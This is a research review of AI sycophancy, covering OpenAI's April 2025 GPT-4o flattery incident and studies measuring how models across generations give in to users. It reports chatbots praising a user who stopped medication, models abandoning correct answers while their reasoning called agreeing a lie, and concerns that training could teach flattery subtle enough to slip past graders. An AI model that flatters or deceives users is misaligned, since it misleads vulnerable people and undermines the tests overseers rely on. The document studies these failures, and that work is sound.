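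*comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (Reiter, 2026) sees little point in ranking models that will soon be obsolete, but considers behaviour shared across models well worth studying because it may be generic rather than specific to one model. Behaviour shared by models from many developers is also unlikely to disappear when one developer releases a new version.

Individual models seem to be getting more repetitive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models from 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures. Answers from the same model became significantly more alike on 17 measures and significantly less alike on five. But answers from different models moved further apart on several measures, even as their overall meaning grew more similar. Whether repetitiveness is getting worse therefore depends partly on how researchers define it.

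Parikh found a reversal when asking 45 models about choices with no right answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Each model received a neutral question and the same sentence with "right?" at the end. In early models the added word made agreement more likely, and in later ones it made agreement less likely:

| Series | Effect of "right?" in early models | Effect in later models |
|---|---|---|
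| GPT | +4 percentage points | −28 |
| Claude | +7 | −32 |
| Qwen | +16 | −11 |

When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh points out that "maybe?" also makes the claim milder, so some of the extra agreement may be reasonable. Even so, a failure that seems to be gone with one wording can be easy to find with another, and someone who tested only "right?" might conclude that models no longer give in to users who fish for agreement.

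Parikh tested 38 models on short scenes in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54, begs for a backdated doctor's note, or wants praise for quitting their job to become a day trader. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

Whether a model held firm depended on its generation, but its way of doing so varied by developer. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the models overall, while Meta's were more likely to question the user's plan. OpenAI's gave fewer warnings and named feelings less often. Release date doesn't explain these differences, so each developer probably passes something on from one model to the next, perhaps through its reward signals or example answers.

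A very specific behaviour can persist across model generations. In Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), all nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave in to a user who wanted to leave nursing school with one semester left because their shop had had a good month. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models each gave two clear warnings, then apologised and offered the warmth the user had asked for. Parikh thinks a reasonable person might do the same, so this may not be a fault.

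The software around a model can matter as much as its version. Parikh also tested how coding agents respond when a user makes a claim that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six in another program, OpenCode. Someone who switched from Gemini CLI to OpenCode could easily think the model had got worse.

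Parikh's tests used only one wording for each behaviour and ran each coding scenario only three times, and Parikh warns that fixed public prompts can enter training data. Newer models also tended to be more capable, with a correlation of 0.92 between capability and release date, so the tests can't show whether newer models hold firm because they are more capable or for some other reason.

### Do errors of ability expire faster than faults of character?

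Queen and Zou describe the expired findings as mostly capability failures, and those that persisted or grew stronger as mostly matters of preference and judgement. This may be because developers compete to make their models more capable and can often check automatically whether an answer is correct. Flattery may be harder to remove if users like it and their approval feeds into training.

The counts by topic support the idea less clearly. Almost the same proportion of findings expired for reasoning (five of nine) as for sycophancy and deception (six of eleven). Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or grew stronger, a slightly higher share than the 11 of 50 overall. With groups this small, one or two findings could change these comparisons.

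The topics also mix ability with character. Sycophancy, for example, includes giving up a correct answer when challenged. That failure no longer appears in newer models, but they may have become better at the task without becoming less inclined to please. The tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has grown stronger, and greater ability may not reduce it, because the question often has no correct answer. This suggests keeping lessons about flattery longer than lessons about arithmetic, though the evidence is only a few findings.

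### Why complaints are weak evidence of decline

Users often complain that a model has got worse since its release. If they are right, an old failure may have come back. But users' standards also rise as they get used to better models, so an unchanged model can seem to get worse.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated the two explanations in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

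They describe a vote with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a minimum standard, r. The voter says that both are bad if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise prefers the answer of higher quality. If r rises, more pairs fail the standard, but the better answer is still the better one. If one of the models got worse, by contrast, it would also start to lose more of its comparisons.

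The votes are consistent with voters' standards rising over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. That share rose in all fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

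Individual voters also became harsher over time. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. They checked for changes in the prompts and the website and found that these did not account for the rise.

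More complaints after an update therefore don't show that a failure has returned. Human ratings can also mislead a developer that trains on them, because people might not be satisfied in 2024 with an answer they accepted in 2023. Chen and colleagues recommend having people judge some unchanged models in the same period for comparison. When they estimated the monthly shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

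*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports a direct test of the usual complaints by a small project called LiveNerf. Shortly after Claude Opus 5.5 launched in September 2026, the project began giving it the same 78 questions every day. Most of the 2,336 questions screened were useless because the model always got them right or always got them wrong, so NinjaHawk chose ones that it sometimes missed. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The differences were not statistically significant. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the test could have missed a small decline, and questions with right answers can't reveal a change in tone.

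Complaints about a particular behaviour are more useful, because somebody can measure it, as OpenAI's staff did with the goblins.

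## What did OpenAI learn from the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, many users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. OpenAI confirmed the fault within days and published two explanations, so outsiders can compare the lessons it drew with what it did afterwards.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to roll out the update |
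| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Saw that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| By 30 April | Published a short explanation |
| 2 May | Published a much longer one |

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Its article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse cases, including a user who wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them. In its longer explanation,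 OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### The patch and the rollback

OpenAI later confirmed that the wording of the old system prompt hadn't caused the sycophancy, though the Sunday patch had made it look like the cause. Willison at first believed it was, after comparing the prompts from before and after the patch, both of which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt had an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one had an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had also written that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". Other observers said the "vibe" phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

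The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

### How several improvements added up to a failure

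The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

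An invented example shows how changes that pass their tests one by one can fail together. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the signal based on users' ratings scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the main signal, then

reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × rating score

and training favours the answer with the higher reward. Suppose also that the engineers have three changes to make and that each lowers w by 0.08.

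| Changes made | w | Reward for honest answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Any one | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Any two | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

An engineer who tests the changes one at a time will find that the honest answer scores higher every time. The honest answer falls behind when w drops below 0.6, even though the main signal's scores for both answers stay the same. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights, and the changes to memory and data may have worked in some other way. The company said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

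Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the simpler diagnosis that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It's less clear whether training on users' thumbs ratings was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models. If OpenAI had used them before without trouble, the lesson is more about how much weight to give them than about whether to use them.

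### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch, and three of them could hardly have caught this failure.

The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which test it on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet included their work in the launch process.

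The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan isn't malicious, but a sycophantic answer can harm them without breaking any rule about forbidden content.

In A/B tests, a small number of users try the new model, and the developer looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI eventually released, which staff called HH, stood out in these tests. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had also based the new reward signal on thumbs ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will tend to look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

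The remaining checks were the "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. Some of the staff said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault before the launch, and the decision to launch was much more at fault than the testing.

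### What OpenAI already knew

Critics objected that OpenAI should not have been surprised. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI's own Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI conceded that it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

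OpenAI had written the lesson down and started work on tests, but it launched the update before they were ready, which is closer to neglect than to forgetting. Georgetown Law's brief also lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams in the previous year and a report that the company had cut the time for safety testing. These may have contributed, but the brief has no evidence linking them to this update.

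Willison called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and listed some planned steps, but did not say how the update had got through testing. Three days later, OpenAI published a longer account that also covered the new reward signal, the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. Willison was delighted with it and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Georgetown Law was still dissatisfied at the end of July, because OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and outsiders could not verify them.

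### The lessons by kind

OpenAI listed its lessons together, but they depend on different things and will go out of date for different reasons.

| Lesson | Kind | When it would stop being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tell this GPT-4o to avoid flattery; go back to the March version | Model-specific | When GPT-4o goes out of service |
| Let poor behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good | Process-level | When metrics capture everything the testers notice |
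| Test for sycophancy before each launch | Process-level | When no plausible change in training could bring sycophancy back |
| Announce even "small" updates and their known limitations | Process-level | When updates no longer change how the model treats people |
| Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers | Failure-class | When user approval no longer influences training |
| Changes that look good separately can do harm together | Failure-class | When developers stop combining changes |
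| People ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | A fact about users | When people stop asking |

Only the first row has clearly stopped applying to ChatGPT, which no longer offers GPT-4o. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that the model was still OpenAI's highest-scoring one for sycophancy when the company withdrew it.

The last row is about how people use ChatGPT, not about a model, a procedure or a cause of failure, so it doesn't fit any of the three kinds. OpenAI called it one of the biggest lessons of the episode and said it hadn't seen as much of this use even a year earlier. A new model may give better advice, but people will bring it the same problems. The stakes also grow with the audience, which went from 500 million people a week at the time of the update to 800 million later in the year. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening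 ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people at 800 million users.

OpenAI had encountered vulnerable users before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a debate inside the company in 2020 about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot friends. Some users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". What OpenAI learned about vulnerable users in 2020 still held in 2025, after several generations of models.

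### What OpenAI did about its promises

The first change to appear was the sycophancy test, which OpenAI had promised in May to add to its launch process. In August, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for its next main model, included results from fixed prompts and from live traffic. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on both (0.052 against 0.145 on the fixed prompts, where lower is better). OpenAI had also scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. It explained that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's answers less than post-training does, so the April 2025 patch, which changed the system prompt, was the weaker kind of fix.

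Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, welcomed the improvement but worried about the method. If training penalises obvious flattery while still rewarding answers that please people, the model may learn to flatter them in ways they don't notice. Test scores could then improve while the problem became harder to see. The measurements from live traffic are some evidence that GPT-5 hadn't just learned to do well on fixed prompts, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too.

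OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives no score for it, and neither do the safety results in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The company may still run the test privately. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it announced that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy", according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has stopped running the test or runs it without publishing the results.

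The record is fuller for the lesson about personal advice, though OpenAI took longer to act on it. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one test for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the August version of GPT-5 and on an October update that it had developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts:

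| Share of responses within OpenAI's policies | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the low August figures don't describe ordinary use. But they show that a model can improve greatly on a sycophancy test and still respond badly to someone in a crisis. A developer that had learned only to test for flattery would have missed those bad responses.

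By November 2025 OpenAI had made both tests part of its standard review before a release. In March 2026 it added versions in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and reacts to the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results from these tests, so the lesson has outlasted several models. However, OpenAI has published little detail about them. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Willison complained that OpenAI explained very little about what the benchmark measures beyond naming its categories.

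OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. It didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. In August 2026 it issued a full safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for new versions of models it had released only a month earlier. The report also gives separate scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT.

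It's harder to tell whether poor behaviour can now block a launch. The public may never learn that a company cancelled or delayed a launch, and OpenAI has released at least one later model despite worse results on some safety tests. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before OpenAI's staff could use it widely. But OpenAI introduced these evaluations after a different incident, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on hard hacking problems, so they are weak evidence that the company was acting on what it learned in April 2025.

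OpenAI did not promise in either explanation to stop training on users' ratings. In the first, it said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", which is still a form of approval, though flattery may be less likely to win it. With GPT-5, the company added a reward that discourages sycophancy. This is a reasonable way to apply the failure-class lesson, but it protects only against the side effect OpenAI already knows about.

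OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that every reward signal "has its quirks". The goblins are an example of a quirk it didn't know about, and a test for sycophancy could not have caught them. They spread from the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI introduced after promising in April 2025 to let users choose from several personalities.

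## Did sycophancy return in later models, and why?

Sycophancy never really went away, and it increased again in some later models. Google's Gemini models became much more sycophantic for one generation and then returned to roughly their earlier level. OpenAI's own sycophancy scores improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A comparison of models from eight companies showed no clear trend since 2024. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different behaviours.

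### Three generations of Gemini

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 with 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. Some contain a false premise, and in others the user claims authority or demands praise. In one, a user who has invented a colour called "Blellow" wants to hear that it is a breakthrough and not a delusion. One model agreed it was a breakthrough, called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci. Keough had an AI model grade all 8,830 responses from 1, for a neutral answer or a suitable refusal, to 5, for enthusiastic validation.

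Each model answered the prompts under three conditions:

- with no special instructions
- with a short system prompt that told it to put truth ahead of agreement and to challenge false premises
- with a longer system prompt that made it identify any persona the user had adopted, check the facts and decide whether to disagree, all before answering

| Generation | Mean score, all three conditions | Mean score, no special instructions |
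|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 |

Keough found that sycophancy scores rose by 0.74 points from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 when the models had no instructions to help them, but by only 0.40 points when averaged across all three conditions. Scores fell back to about the 2.0 level with Gemini 3.0, and the small difference between those two generations could be chance.

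Much of the renewed sycophancy was flattery. When users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities and the models had no special instructions, the 2.0 models refused or corrected them in 72% of responses, the 2.5 models in 43% and the 3.0 models in 63%. But on prompts with false assumptions about the world, the 2.5 models did slightly better than the 2.0 models across all conditions combined, so a developer that tested only for false assumptions would have missed the increase in flattery.

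The short system prompt cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and for demands for praise it cut the score from 3.27 to 1.28. It beat the longer prompt on seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.0 Flash. So the advice to tell the model plainly to put truth first held for three generations, but the advice to keep the instruction simple failed on one of the newest models. But Keough designed the test prompts to tempt models into agreeing, so the results can't show whether the instruction also makes a model contradict users who are right.

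The grader, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested and got the best score. Keough checked its grades against those of DeepSeek V3, a model from a different company. In the one batch that covered all three generations, DeepSeek scored each generation about half a point more leniently, so bias towards the newest generation probably doesn't explain the pattern. Human ratings gave the grader much weaker support. Five people, including Keough and three family members, rated 73 responses, and their sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with the grader's (0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The rise and fall in sycophancy is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

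Keough's data can't explain why Gemini 2.5 relapsed, so this is a clear recurrence but not evidence that Google forgot a lesson.

### OpenAI's scores, and what happens in longer arguments

On OpenAI's fixed prompts, the default GPT-5 model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the version that reasons before answering did slightly better still. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that the default model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

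Outsiders can't easily extend this series to later models. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the latest scores, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Outsiders would learn little about progress since GPT-5 from a new sycophancy score unless OpenAI gave both models the same test.

Developers can get around this by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic reported that every model it studied from either company, except OpenAI's o3, was sycophantic to some degree.

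Independent researchers have since tested newer models in much longer conversations. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had an AI model play a mistaken user who raised a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The user believed something false in half of the conversations and took a stereotype for granted in the other half. The researchers counted it as a collapse when the tested model stated the user's belief as a general truth.

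| Model | False belief: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on a five-turn test about stereotypes, but it gave in to one in five users when the argument went on longer. Some failures on false beliefs came from ignorance, since each model got between two and eight of the 100 questions wrong at the start. In most failures, though, the model first answered correctly and gave in later.

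Some of the models also show their reasoning, and in 50–89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. More knowledge alone therefore won't fix this kind of sycophancy. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie.

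Few real users argue for 25 turns without conceding anything, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the tested models. The test included no older generation of the commercial models, so it can't show whether they had got better or worse.

### The trend across developers

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) plots sycophancy against model release date. Conlon and Schwardmann used 30 decision problems from economics and related fields, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each problem they wrote two opening messages, one from a user leaning each way, and sent all 60 messages to each of 54 models from eight companies. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

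Every model gave more support than opposition. The earliest models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but among models released since 2024 the increase was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if that trend were real, models would need about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as a version prompted to take the user's side.

A flat average doesn't rule out sycophancy returning at one company. Gemini could get worse while another developer's models improved, and the average would hardly change. The measure is also fairly coarse. About a quarter of the results contained no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as perfectly balanced. They also rated only the first reply, so a model that starts out balanced and gives in later would still count as balanced.

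*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini with older OpenAI models. The newer models agreed with users' opinions much less often and took a neutral position much more often. The researchers conclude that developers had "reshaped" sycophancy rather than eliminated it. A neutral answer is reasonable when a question has no agreed answer, but it can also leave out something the user doesn't want to hear.

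### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they describe. A model can be sycophantic about the user's beliefs or about the user as a person, either openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table shows how many papers cover each type, and some papers cover several.

| What the model panders to | Openly | Indirectly |
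|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | 44 (accepts the user's error) | 11 (leaves the error uncorrected) |
| An opinion or preference | 30 (endorses it) | 16 (selects evidence that favours it) |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 (praises them) | 1 (lowers its standards) |
| The user's emotions | 11 (endorses them without good reason) | 5 (avoids anything uncomfortable) |

Researchers know most about the type of sycophancy that is easiest to score, in which a model abandons a correct fact, and far less about the types nearer the bottom of the table, including the personal flattery for which GPT-4o became notorious.

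The choice of test can reverse a model's ranking, so a developer could truthfully cite either a good or a bad result. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon facts when users object, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to people who want advice.

Seen this way, most of the trends are compatible:

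| Source | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Keough | Validation of the user, including praise on demand | Up in Gemini 2.5, back down in Gemini 3.0 |
| OpenAI | Overall sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT | Down from GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Arguments for the user's side | No clear change since 2024 |
| The multilingual study | Open agreement with opinions | Down, with more neutral answers |

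In the Stanford re-test, models likewise gave way less on facts but offered more praise tailored to the user. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's test, but Ye and colleagues report that it remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which includes subtler behaviour such as accepting a user's one-sided account of a quarrel.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most regarded pandering to a user's beliefs as sycophantic, whether open or subtle. In behaviour towards the user as a person, they reliably recognised only open flattery and undeserved praise as sycophantic, and they were divided over a gentle tone or softened criticism.

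OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 warmer. It promised small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which it called "not flattery". In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that "Great question!" now appeared in answers where it hadn't before. If OpenAI's tests didn't count compliments like these, they could show no rise in sycophancy even if the user was right.

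If a developer records only "we fixed sycophancy", nobody can check that lesson. A useful record would name the behaviour, the test and the number of conversation turns. It would also help the developer notice when a fix for one type of sycophancy has not affected the others.

### Where in training sycophancy begins

Commercial developers rarely let outsiders examine a half-trained model, but some research groups publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can test these in order to see when a behaviour appears. The base model is the model at the end of pretraining, before it has become an assistant.

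Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and distinguished two behaviours. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" added to a multiple-choice question. The other is capitulation, in which the model abandons an answer it has already given after the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

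Simply counting changed answers can mislead, because a model may keep its answer either because the user had little influence on it or because it was very sure to begin with. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, or how strongly it prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests:

lead = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

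The push is how much the user's remark reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Here is an invented example with two models that feel the same push of 1.9 (using natural logarithms):

| | Own answer | Suggested answer | Lead | Lead after the push | Switches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 0.7 | −1.2 | Yes |
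| Model B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | No |

The user's remark shifted Model B's preference as much as the other model's, but Model B looks more resistant because it preferred its original answer strongly enough to keep it. On a harder question, where it preferred its answer less strongly, it would switch too. Post-training tends to make models firmer in their answers, so a new model can score better on a sycophancy test while giving the user's opinion as much weight as the old one did.

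Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested. The models deferred more to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong. Post-training changed how much they deferred, but not how they ranked the sources. Some deference is sensible because a professor's opinion is evidence, but it becomes a fault when the model abandons a well-supported answer.

Capitulation showed a different pattern. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared questions on which the models had been equally confident. When the user also named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up confident answers about as often as unsure ones. This looks more like compliance than weighing evidence, since a model that was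 weighing evidence would presumably keep its confident answers more often.

Tang and colleagues saw something similar in three versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Within 25 turns, the base model endorsed the user's stereotype in 8% of conversations, compared with 44% for the version trained to follow instructions and 62% for the version trained to reason. But the base model's replies were repetitive and barely engaged with the user, so its low rate isn't good evidence that it resisted the stereotype.

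Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, give a different account of when capitulation starts. They followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints and found that most showed both behaviours before post-training. Each test began with a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user express an opinion, object or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control because early checkpoints often change their verdict even when the user has expressed no view.

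The two methods may explain much of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues looked at correct answers that the model had reached itself, while Huang and Cai supplied a verdict that the model might never have chosen. It's probably easier to abandon somebody else's answer. The models also differed, and Huang and Cai found that the starting point varied a good deal:

- In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation jumped late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. Before that, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon its verdict than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps the figure was 59 points.
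- In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 points to 27 when the developers trained the model on example answers.
- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already there at the first checkpoint the researchers could test.

Developers now put some assistant-style material into pretraining, so separating pretraining from later training does little to explain where sycophancy comes from. The type of data seems to matter more than when the model is trained on it.

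### How much of the blame belongs to preference data?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that developers train models on people's preference for answers that agree with them. OpenAI gave this as part of its explanation for the sycophancy in April 2025. Several studies from 2026 suggest that preference data contributes less than many researchers had assumed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. They used SycEval, ELEPHANT and an older test of whether a model repeats the user's opinions. Averaging their results over the three models gives these scores, where higher means more sycophantic:

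| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct facts (SycEval) | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeating the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Pandering when giving advice (ELEPHANT) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In the advice test, nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came from training on example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with sycophancy, and the datasets that triggered it most were all collections of example answers. They regard this as suggestive evidence of the cause, not proof.

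Base models scored high for sycophancy on SycEval, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly keep their answers when a user only expresses doubt. The difference may arise because SycEval's simulated user goes on to offer justifications and citations, and base models may follow an argument that looks well supported.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded examples from three public collections of preference data, in which people had chosen between answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because people often chose an agreeable answer when the user was right.

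The collections gave different results when users were wrong. On mistaken moral and personal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. "Human preference" is therefore too broad an explanation for sycophancy, because the result depends on whom a developer asks and what it asks them to judge.

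People who receive the advice may not want endless agreement either. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 participants made decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The differences were tiny and the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so this doesn't show that people dislike flattery, but it counts against the idea that the market will keep pushing developers towards more of it.

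These findings don't rule out OpenAI's reward signal as a cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested didn't go through ChatGPT's training. The findings do suggest that removing the signal returns a model to its ordinary level of sycophancy rather than eliminating it.

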